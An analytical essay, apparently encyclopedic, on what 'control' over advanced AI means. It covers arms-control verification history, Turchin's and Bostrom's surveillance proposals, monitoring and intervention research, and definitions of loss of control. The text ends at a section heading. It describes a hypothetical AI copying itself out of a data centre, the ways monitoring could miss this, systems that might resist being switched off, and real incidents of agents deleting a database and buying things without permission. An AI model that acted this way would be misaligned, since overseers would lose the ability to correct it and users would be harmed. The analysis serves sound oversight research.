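# Definitions of control over advanced AI and the adequacy of monitoring regimes

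## What control, monitoring and intervention mean

Control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to gather information about the dangers of AI systems and to act on it in time. This definition follows one that Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, gave for global dangers in general. Engineers, army officers and arms inspectors use the word differently. Governments and companies have to decide how closely to monitor AI development and what the monitors may do when they find a problem. Whether an arrangement is adequate depends a good deal on which meaning of control they have in mind. For example, an inspectorate can be excellent at checking AI development but have no power to direct it.

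### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The usual example is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide. An earthquake that levels one city is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the rest of humanity can rebuild.

The term "advanced AI" has no agreed boundary, but it usually covers general-purpose systems near the limit of what developers can build, and the more capable systems that may follow them. One example is a program that is told to fix a faulty web shop, then reads the code, writes a correction and tests it with little human help. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system an AI agent. The paper, a synthesis of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, also defines two higher levels of ability. Artificial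 general intelligence can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and artificial superintelligence can do any cognitive work far beyond human level.

A road with a speed limit illustrates the remaining terms. Monitoring is gathering information about an activity without any power to change it, as a roadside camera does when it records the speed of every car. Verification is judging from monitoring data whether somebody keeps a rule or an agreement, as a clerk does by comparing the recorded speeds with the limit. An intervention is an act that stops, limits or redirects a dangerous activity, such as a police officer waving a car to the side. Enforcement compels people to keep a rule or penalises them for breaking it, as a court does when it fines the driver a month later. Either intervention or enforcement can occur without the other. The fine arrives long after any danger from the speeding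 has passed, and an officer may stop a law-abiding driver because the bridge ahead is down. A monitoring regime consists of the rules, bodies and instruments for watching an activity, along with whatever powers of intervention go with them. In this example, it includes the limit, the camera, the clerk, the officer and the court.

Arms control specialists distinguish watching from acting in much the same way. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the work into stages. The first is monitoring, which takes the form of surveillance or reconnaissance. Surveillance is a continuous or periodic watch on one place, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out with tamper-proof cameras in nuclear facilities. Reconnaissance is a single mission with a definite target. Analysts then process the data and try to decide whether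 they show a violation, and officials weigh how much the violation matters. The final stage is the response, which can range from silence to withdrawal from the treaty. SIPRI puts the response outside verification and prefers the word "compliance" for the whole sequence.

*The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, a study of arms control up to 1993, cites a similar definition from government experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, in which verification also ends in an informed judgement about whether a party is meeting its obligations. The study treats sanctions as closely related to verification but not as part of it. Under either definition, verification is complete once the verifier has correctly reported a violation, regardless of the response.

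Software engineers use "verification" differently in technical papers on AI. For Song and colleagues, it means giving grounds to believe that a system meets its specification, or in their gloss, "did I build the system right?" Verifying a model in this sense does not show whether a company has kept a promise to a government.

### Checking and steering

English uses the word "control" for both checking and steering without distinguishing them. Checking means comparing what people did with what they declared or promised, while steering means making something go where one wants. On a French train, the *contrôleur* checks tickets, whereas an English speaker who mentions the person in control of the train means the driver.

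The Western European Union, a defence pact of West European states, used "control" in the sense of checking when it named its Agency for the Control of Armaments. The agency described its checks and inspections in an information note, *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1964). According to an account in CVCE's digital archive, governments made declarations, and teams of three experts checked them by visiting barracks, depots and factories on a programme announced beforehand. France kept the experts out of its nuclear installations.

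In December 1948, during a parliamentary exchange about the future of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, the British MP Christopher Hollis asked whether the government knew that translating the French *contrôle* as "control" in international documents risked "serious and avoidable international misunderstanding". According to Hansard, Christopher Mayhew, answering for the Foreign Office, agreed that the French word often has a narrower and more technical sense. He saw no difficulty in this case, because French statements made it clear that France meant no less by the *contrôle* of Ruhr industry than Britain meant by control. The exchange shows that the risk of confusion was recognised, but it doesn't record an actual misunderstanding, and it concerned coal and steel rather than weapons.

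Russian has separate words for the two senses of "control". The *Glossary of Arms Control Terms* (1988) from FBIS, a US government translation service, translates *kontrol'* as "monitoring" when the object is nuclear explosions and as "verification" when it is compliance with a treaty. A *kontrol'naya komissiya* is a verification commission. "Control equipment", such as the mechanism that loads a missile, is *apparatura upravleniya*, from the ordinary word for running or steering something. The exception is *kontrol' nad vooruzheniyami*, literally "*kontrol'* over armaments", which is used for "arms control" and which FBIS marks as a Soviet translation of the English term.

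That entry helps explain a Cold War exchange. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts that the American adviser John McCloy then insisted that inspectors must be able to confirm what each side kept as well as what it destroyed. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, replied that his country favoured "the most thorough and strict international control" over disarmament measures but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". His position makes sense if control means checking, because inspectors could then be allowed to count the missiles that were scrapped but not those that stayed in service. If control meant steering, he would be close to contradicting himself by supporting disarmament while refusing any control over arms. The Russian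 phrase for what he opposed was probably *kontrol' nad vooruzheniyami*, which later became the Russian name for arms control.

Both senses had been in use since the first American and Soviet plans for nuclear disarmament, in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, for the United States, proposed an international authority to take charge of "all phases of the development and use of atomic energy". His government would yield its "national control" to that authority in stages. Control here must mean command, since it is something a government can yield. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, answered five days later with a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Methods for ensuring that states observed the ban would follow.

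The Soviet position on what a control body should do narrowed between 1928 and the early 1950s. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), an account by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, describes a Soviet draft convention of 1928 under which a control commission would have issued decisions binding on every party and helped to keep disarmed states secure. By the early 1950s, the Soviet Union wanted international control bodies only to verify compliance, leaving any punishment of violators to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto.

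The parties had real differences about who should inspect what, and when, so the double meaning of "control" only partly explains the dispute. SIPRI traces it to the two countries' different historical, cultural and social experiences. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that the Soviet Union, which was militarily weaker, did not want foreign inspectors collecting intelligence while nobody disarmed. Even *contrôle* as French lawyers and diplomats use the word was contentious. Klein's *Désarmement ou « arms control »* says that it and the international climate prevented a general agreement in 1955. The double meaning made the parties' differences harder for outsiders to follow, because a government could declare support for strict control and mean only that it would accept some form of inspection.

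### A thermostat and an inspectorate

Song and colleagues, like engineers, use "control" to mean steering. They define it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop". A household thermostat is a simple example. If its sensor measures 17 degrees and the owner has set it to 20, the thermostat turns the boiler on. When the room reaches 20 degrees, it turns the boiler off. Each action changes what the sensor measures next, and that measurement determines the next action. If somebody cuts the wire to the boiler, the sensor still measures the temperature accurately, but the thermostat can no longer change it.

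A hypothetical inspectorate watches 50 large AI data centres, which house the chips companies use to train and run AI systems. The operators report what they are running, and the inspectorate can order any of the centres to shut down. It has the parts of a thermostat: reports for sensing, staff who compare them with the rules, and shutdown orders for acting. In this example, an AI system in one centre has begun to copy itself to computers outside. Nobody intended this, and nobody will be able to undo it once the copies are widespread.

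The inspectorate may not see the incident. The operator may hide it or may not have noticed it, or the system may be running in a fifty-first building that nobody registered. Other gaps are less obvious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which analyses control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, lists distorted data, data without enough detail and indicators that lag behind events. For example, a report of each building's monthly electricity use could be completely accurate and contain no trace of the copying.

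Staff can also misjudge the information they receive. An inspector might, for example, mistake unusual outgoing traffic for a routine backup. Evidence of this kind is seldom conclusive. SIPRI gives the example of a treaty that forbade any increase of more than 5 per cent in a missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry), where the available techniques might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. After investigating many false alarms, inspectors will want to raise the threshold for an inquiry, but they will then miss more of the real cases.

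A correct judgement is of no use if the inspectorate lacks the power to act on it. The operator may ignore the order, or a court may suspend it. The inspectorate may also have authority over the building but not over the computers to which the system is copying itself, in which case the danger continues elsewhere even though the operator obeys. Control engineers distinguish observability, which means that the measurements are enough to reveal a system's state, from controllability, which means that the available actions are enough to change it.

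Finally, every step can work and the response can still come too late. Suppose the operators report every Monday, and the copying starts on a Tuesday and is complete by Friday. The next Monday's report is complete and honest, and the staff read it correctly that day. The operator shuts the building down on Tuesday, four days after the last copy has left. Chin and colleagues list action at the wrong time as one way intervention fails, alongside a complete breakdown of action and action in the wrong place.

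### Why the choice of definition matters

If the inspectorate lost its power to order a shutdown and nothing else changed, it could still find out, just as well as before, what the 50 operators are doing and whether they keep the rules. But it could not stop the copying unless an operator chose to cooperate or somebody else stepped in. A regime that only monitors can therefore pass a strict test of checking and fail even the mildest test of steering. Anyone who calls such a regime "control" without saying which sense they mean leaves out what most people would want to know.

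After the First World War, the Allies set up an Inter-Allied Control Commission to verify that Germany did not rearm. According to *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, Germany was rearming almost openly from 1923, three years before the commission's work ended. The study concludes that verification is powerless against an organised will to cheat. The German authorities did hide equipment, so the failure was partly one of detection. But if much of the rearmament was nearly open, more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

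The best argument for a regime that only watches is deterrence. People who expect to be found out may behave better, even if nobody intervenes. The same study lists deterring cheats and building confidence between the parties as the two functions of verification. The argument is persuasive for deliberate violations if exposure hurts the violator, which usually requires somebody ready to respond. It is much weaker for accidents. The operator in the example never decided to let the system copy itself, so fear of exposure could at most have made the company more careful beforehand.

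The body that monitors does not have to be the body that intervenes. A smoke alarm doesn't put out fires, but a house with an alarm and a fire station nearby is reasonably well protected. Under the Soviet scheme of the 1950s, inspectors would verify compliance and the Security Council could punish violations. Whether such a division amounts to control in the steering sense depends on the whole chain, including how long a report takes to pass from one body to the other and how likely the second body is to do nothing. If a minister rather than the inspectorate holds the power to shut down the 50 data centres, the regime may be just as good, provided the minister can be reached in time.

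## The definition in existential risk research

In existential risk research, "control" usually means steering the whole world's use of dangerous technology. Turchin (2018) arrived at his definition in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* while sorting about a hundred proposals for keeping humanity alive into plans. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe. Plan B is to survive one, for instance in a bunker, a submarine or a colony on Mars, and Plan C is to leave records for whoever comes next. Control belongs to Plan A, and Turchin sees most ideas for prevention as ideas about how to monitor enough.

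### A definition in two wordings

Turchin first defines control as "the ability to monitor, envision and act" on many actual and potential sources of risk. One paragraph later, he says control consists of "passive information gathering and ability to act". The second wording drops envisioning, the ability to foresee what a present activity could lead to. He doesn't explain the change and was probably abbreviating.

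The missing word matters in practice. Turchin asks how anybody could tell whether a scientist inserting genes into a virus is making a safe viral vector (a harmless virus that carries genes into cells, as some vaccines do) or a dangerous flu. A laboratory camera could record the work, but neither the footage nor a police officer at the door could settle the question. Somebody has to know what the altered virus would do if it escaped. Without that knowledge, the authorities have no good reason to use force, even if they have footage of the work.

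Elsewhere in the paper Turchin gives foresight a large role. When he considers putting an AI system in charge of prevention, he assumes that control "is mainly about correctly predicting the future". He also says that large institutions tend to use too much force because they predict badly, whereas people who see a danger early can deal with it gently. For example, an inspector who spots a risky experiment at the planning stage can ask for a different design, but if she spots it after the virus has escaped, the government may have to close a city. The short wording still works, but only if "information" covers what an activity could lead to as well as what is happening now.

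Turchin adds a requirement that the level of control be "higher than the level of accidents". He uses "accidents" loosely, since his examples of danger include a terrorist with a virus and a dictator who builds a doomsday machine, so the word has to cover any event, deliberate or not, that could grow into a catastrophe. "Level" is a harder problem because the comparison requires a common scale, and Turchin gives none. One could count accidents per year or rank them by damage, and measure control by the number of inspectors, the share of laboratories they visit or the hours a ministry needs to shut a laboratory down. A country with 40 inspectors and 12 laboratory leaks a year has a higher number for control than for accidents, but the inspectors might catch every leak or none. The comparison starts to make sense when control and accidents are measured in the same unit, for instance by asking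 what share of leaks the inspectors stop, or whether they arrive before a leak has spread.

### Why control would have to grow

The argument behind the requirement takes up only a few lines in Turchin's paper. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A technological catastrophe happens when a dangerous technology reaches a dangerous actor. The actor may be malicious, or may simply be a programmer who overestimates his ability to control an AI system.
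2. Progress makes dangerous technologies cheaper and more powerful.
3. As they become cheaper, more people can get hold of them.
4. The number of dangerous combinations of technology and actor therefore grows.
5. A single combination may be enough to end humanity, and nobody can repair that afterwards.
6. Prevention therefore needs stronger control over technologies and actors.
7. The control must cover the whole Earth, because any gap would become one of the "havens" for dangerous work.

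The fourth step multiplies the number of dangerous technologies by the number of groups that could obtain each one. If three technologies are each within reach of 100 groups, there are 300 pairings of a group with a technology. If progress puts six technologies within reach of 1,000 groups each, there are 6,000 pairings, twenty times as many, although the number of technologies has only doubled. Most pairings are harmless because most groups are. But if the share of reckless or malicious groups stays the same, the number of dangerous pairings also increases twentyfold.

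Steps 2 and 3 hold for some technologies much better than for others. They hold poorly for nuclear weapons, because an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are still hard to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose case for control is close to Turchin's, points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that only nine states have nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and that no private group is believed ever to have had one. AI is somewhere in between. Few organisations can afford the data centres that train the largest systems, but copying and running a finished system costs far less than training it.

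Step 6 depends on defences falling behind. If a cheap vaccine against every engineered flu existed, a thousand more people able to engineer such a flu would matter much less. Turchin himself mentions remedies that need no worldwide control. One is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Another is for society to become wiser about the consequences of its inventions faster than it invents, which he says could be an alternative to "invasive totalitarian control".

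The last step holds only for dangers that a single place can release on everyone. Bostrom contrasts greenhouse emissions with a virus that could kill billions after one release. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who are not caught. With the virus, one country that refuses to monitor its laboratories undoes the precautions of all the others. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, which is the same idea as Turchin's haven. An AI system that copies itself from one data centre to computers all over the world would be closer to the virus than to the emissions.

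### Who would do the controlling

*The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) turned the argument into a specification. The paper is an unfinished draft, with editing queries still in the text, and most of it is a mathematical model of how fast the risk grows. It ends by proposing a system that would license a limited number of groups to use dangerous technology and ensure that they follow safety rules. The system must be global, covering the whole Earth and any colonies in space, because an exempt territory would attract dangerous research. It must be intelligent enough to work out the best safety rules and recognise dangerous activity early. It must also be powerful, with some kind of law enforcement agency.

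The word "intelligent" restores the foresight that the short definition left out. But all three requirements are minimums. A system meets them more fully as its reach, knowledge and force increase, and the list gives the system's builders no reason to stop increasing them.

Governments could be in charge. Turchin describes a stronger United Nations that would develop in stages, starting with joint research, then international law, then a global authority for preventing risks, and finally "active shields", which are future technologies for policing other technologies. He says that cooperation between governments is the best-established method, as in the response to Ebola, and that it suits dangers people already understand. He worries about how to unite the planet without a war and who could restrain the resulting government.

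Citizens could also do much of the monitoring themselves. The writer David Brin proposed a "transparent society" in which everybody can monitor everybody else. Turchin expects such decentralised monitoring to cope better with new risks, because governments adapt slowly. But it has little power over people who keep their work secret, and it offers hardly any intervention.

The remaining peaceful-sounding candidate is an AI system, although Turchin classes it as revolutionary because it would have to take over the world. If control is mainly prediction, the best predictor would make the best controller. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny" that would be safe and would help people manage other global risks. Turchin thinks a superintelligent control system would be the most stable long-term solution, since it could foresee catastrophes far in advance. But he also regards AI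 as the biggest existential risk, so "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk". Because a hostile system would prevent a second attempt, the first would have to succeed, which he calls very unlikely.

Turchin lists a fourth possibility, a totalitarian world government that comes to power through a world war or a superweapon, but says he doesn't advocate it. He prefers to begin with cooperation and decentralised monitoring, move to a democratic "super UN", and later give it a narrow AI system that cannot improve itself. He expects every version of Plan A to end at almost the same point, with worldwide surveillance and some form of AI. If he is right, the versions differ more in whether anyone can remove the controllers than in what the controllers can see.

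### Bostrom's preventive policing

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

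The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to settle problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

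To show how the features combine, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. The usual precautions would fail because other scientists would rediscover the secret, the materials are in every house, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

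This again combines monitoring and intervention, applied to individuals. For dangers that come from states, Bostrom wants global governance strong enough to make them cooperate. He doesn't think surveillance alone would be enough. A government that saw everything within its borders could enforce any limit on emissions, but it might never agree to one. Better control at home may even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

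His illustration of extreme preventive policing is the "freedom tag", a device that everybody wears around the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a monitoring station. An official there can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Other software and other people watch the officials to prevent abuse. The tag blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold names and faces until investigators need them.

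Bostrom estimates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about 140 US dollars per person a year, or a little over a trillion dollars for eight billion people. He doesn't estimate the cost at today's prices. He adds that the system might pay for itself by making many crimes almost impossible. Whether it would catch the people it is meant to catch depends on how long the preparations for a particular danger take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from behaviour that society wants to allow. Turchin's example of the two viruses raises this last problem, which a camera around the scientist's neck would not solve either.

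Bostrom also argues that it may be too late to start building such a system once the danger appears. Building a reliable one would take many years, whereas a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow and leave governments days or hours to respond. So a state might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system fully on.

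### The same pair in the Singapore Consensus

Technical AI researchers use much the same pair of ideas on a smaller scale. Song and colleagues called the third chapter of their 2025 synthesis "Control: Monitoring & Intervention". They leave AI policy aside, don't claim that their definitions are better than others, and write about controlling AI systems rather than populations. The monitoring methods they discuss include filters and logs that cover a system's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and tools built into chips that show who is running what. The interventions include off-switches, chips that block unauthorised jobs, and procedures for replacing a harmful output with a safe one. They treat very capable systems separately because such systems might try to prevent people from switching them off.

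Foresight hardly appears in the chapter's account of control. Song and colleagues cover forecasting in their first chapter, on risk assessment, and say that the assessments should inform control. Their definition therefore matches Turchin's short wording, with the envisioning done separately. This division of labour is reasonable in a laboratory, provided that the people who make the forecasts can reach the people who can shut the system down.

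They also give a condition from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that resembles Turchin's "higher than". For guarantees of safety to be possible, a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. A thermostat connected only to a boiler, for example, can respond to cold but not to a heatwave. On this reading, control is sufficient when it has a suitable response to every kind of trouble that can arise. This at least compares like with like, but it doesn't provide a number, and Song and colleagues say that researchers have yet to work out how to formulate such measures for people who oversee AI.

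They also recommend research that looks beyond single AI systems, on tracing how people use AI, checking the identity of AI agents online, and tracking where AI chips go, legally or illegally. Monitoring at this scale is hard to do without watching people, and they name privacy as a difficulty in tracing usage. They warn that looking for malicious users can obstruct researchers who attack a system to find its flaws. Switching a system off can do harm too, if it is driving a car and nothing takes over.

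### Tyranny and error

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that control on Bostrom's scale could itself cause a disaster. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say its provisions underpin much of American surveillance today. Fear of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build up military secrecy that did little to stop the weapons from spreading. Such powers are easier to justify when the threat is greater, and easiest when the threat is extinction.

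They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the disaster's size and severity. This correlation may not be causal, because governments may use extra powers when a disaster is already going badly in ways the researchers did not measure. The historical cases are more persuasive because the powers in them at least clearly outlasted the emergency.

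Cremer and Kemp's second complaint is that the surveillance might not work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is limited evidence against the freedom tag, which would record far more than any existing programme, but better evidence against the partial systems that governments are more likely to build. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are often the organisations that run the surveillance: powerful states, their military industries and very large technology firms. A tag on every citizen would do little to stop a weapons programme that the government itself had ordered.

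Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everybody who might misuse them. They cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on changing the weather for war. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge any drastic measure, since citizens would bear the risk. Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development hardly realistic but favours slowing particular lines of research, so the disagreement is partly about how much a ban can achieve. A ban still requires control, because somebody has to detect violations and be able to stop them. But it may reduce the number of people to watch from billions to the staff of a few hundred laboratories or data centres, a considerable gain for anyone worried about tyranny.

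Defenders of political liberty argue instead that free societies are better at producing protection. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, accepts Bostrom's urn but adds "antidotes", inventions that make an earlier danger harmless. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without a camera in every laboratory. The essay argues for drawing balls faster and several at a time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before its antidote half the time. If they draw two at a time, the black ball and its antidote sometimes come out together, so the chance that the black ball comes out first falls to 44 per cent. With five at a time, it falls to 28 per cent.

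The calculation is sound for that urn, but it optimistically assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use the antidote as soon as they draw it. Bostrom doubts that there is any protective technology against nuclear weapons, and a newly designed vaccine still has to reach billions of people. The argument is weakest for the dangers that worry Bostrom most, which spread within days of their discovery.

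The essay's argument about error is stronger. A central authority that decides which research to allow will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes may last because nobody else is free to work on the alternative. For example, laser enrichment of uranium could produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. If an international body banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea might not. The ban would then hold back the peaceful use more than the dangerous one. The essay concludes that a global surveillance state would probably raise existential risk overall.

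Bostrom anticipated much of this. He writes that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad one might never permit the experiments that could show people something better. He offers his argument as a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He told Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general protection against black balls would require. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader complained that the essay had overlooked this, and its author conceded some sloppy wording.

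The misreading is understandable. At the head of the paper, under "Policy Implications", Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He limits his case to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But this will not reassure a reader who fears tyranny, because he also says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everybody else, and that the means need not be fully legitimate.

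Bostrom's practical reply is that design can reduce the danger. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only what they needed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The Patriot Act fits that suggestion fairly well, since 45 days is not long to design safeguards. It also fits Cremer and Kemp's account, because governments went on using the powers once they existed. Bostrom would have to show that a system designed in calm times would still have its safeguards after the first emergency.

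### Too much control

Turchin includes the objection in his criteria for judging a plan, which are how likely it is to succeed, how likely it is to prevent other plans from working, and how likely it is to become an existential risk itself. He calls the last of these the plan's collateral risk, and rates it high for both world government and friendly AI. He guesses that some version of Plan A would have a 10 per cent chance of averting an otherwise certain catastrophe, compared with 1 per cent for Plan B, but adds that collateral risks may make the most promising versions of Plan A less useful than they seem.

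The risk of tyranny complicates the rule that control must be higher than the level of accidents, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without any regime the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10 per cent. A moderate regime cuts that chance to 5 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. A very strict regime cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent but has a 12 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk is about 6 per cent under the moderate regime and about 13 per cent under the strict one, which is therefore worse than no regime even though it stops far more accidents. This calculation treats permanent tyranny as equal to extinction. Not everyone would agree, although Turchin notes that many people count eternal totalitarianism as an existential risk. Anyone who thinks tyranny is less bad than extinction can accept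 a stricter regime, but beyond some point more control still does more harm than good.

A regime can also be excessive because it punishes innocent people. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt the destruction of a city. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent, yet he expects that the public would strongly support such a policy once a few cities lay in ruins. The proportion of innocent people among the accused could be even higher if everybody were monitored. Suppose that software could identify 99 per cent of his 8,000 potential destroyers and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every potential destroyer, and still miss 80 people who were each able to destroy a city. Such a regime would be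 both too harsh and too weak, and adjusting the software to reduce one kind of error would increase the other.

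## Other definitions of control over AI

Turchin's definition of control, the ability to gather information about dangers and to act on it, fits any dangerous technology. People who write specifically about AI more often define control as the system doing what somebody tells it to do. Safety engineers define it as keeping the system's effects within safe limits. A broader definition is that people can still set goals and reach them, whatever the machines around them are doing. The same arrangement can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so an inspector who knows only that AI must stay "under control" doesn't know what to look for.

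### Control over the AI system

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of the limits of AI, defines control as one system's ability to influence another so as to reach desired states. In this sense, a driver controls a car if turning the wheel takes her where she wants to go. The survey adds that such control does not guarantee safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

Unlike a steering wheel, an AI system also has to interpret its orders. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car and the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a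 toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

With each step from explicit to delegated control, the car uses more judgement and the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. Their own foolish or malicious orders can do harm if they keep control, and letting the AI system decide may keep them safe but means they are no longer in charge.

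This conclusion depends on an all-or-nothing standard. Yampolskiy analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He accepts that people can fully control a program that only plays noughts and crosses, but holds that for existential dangers "there is no such thing as partial safety". Most real decisions fall between these two cases. A passenger whose car chooses where to stop gives up a little control for much more safety, and most people would accept that. The argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises complete control over a superintelligence, but it is little help in judging how much control over a particular system is enough.

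*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It leaves out explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe and sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey my orders". It leaves out delegated control because that gives up human command from the start. The definition therefore excludes the car that drives to the gym, although its passenger has less control than any of the other passengers.

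Their phrase "predict or steer" also combines two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Nobody can predict the next move of a strong chess program, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But its owner can predict that it will play legal moves and stop when she closes the window. Uuk and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict, which is true of the individual moves. For the dangers of AI, whether people can predict the limits of what a system will do often matters more than whether they can predict each action.

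They used this definition to choose which evidence to examine, and narrowed the scope further to systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. The review would therefore have excluded an experiment on tired supervisors who approve whatever a system proposes, whatever its results. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, and the AI systems in them dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

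Uuk and colleagues say that a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions will remain controllable. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires controllability, distinguishes it from alignment. It treats alignment as what shapes a system's default behavior, and controllability as whether the system still yields to explicit authority when that default is unsafe or people disagree about it. A system can suit its users in ordinary conversation and still continue after a stop signal. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Uuk and colleagues are describing a perfectly aligned system, which would stop when told. But nobody can confirm perfect alignment by watching ordinary conversations, so an inspector has good reason to test the stop signal separately.

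### Two official wordings

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI guides companies on their duties under the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of research on AI risks, uses a stricter definition, which requires that AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining ...". *The Singapore Consensus* uses almost the same definition. For the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Chin and colleagues similarly describe AI systems operating outside human control.

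*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code with the 2025 report using two incidents. A coding system deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Operator, an OpenAI program that carries out tasks on the web, bought something without asking when its user had only wanted to know the cheapest option. Both incidents count as loss of control under a literal reading of the Code, because neither user could reliably direct the system. They don't count under the report's wording, because people could easily stop the systems afterwards.

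Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters wanted to include such small incidents. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Their reading of the legal text is reasonable, but it would be a poor guide to what companies should record because, as they also point out, small failures can give warning of large ones. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a broader definition, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

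The word "anyone's" also means that the report's definition doesn't cover a system controlled by someone other than its developer. If criminals steal an AI system and use it to empty bank accounts, the system is still under someone's control. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view, so the theft counts as a loss of control because the developer can no longer steer the stolen copy. A monitoring regime based on the report's definition would leave the theft to the police and the security services, whereas one based on the developer's point of view would have to track where the copies are.

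### Control over effects

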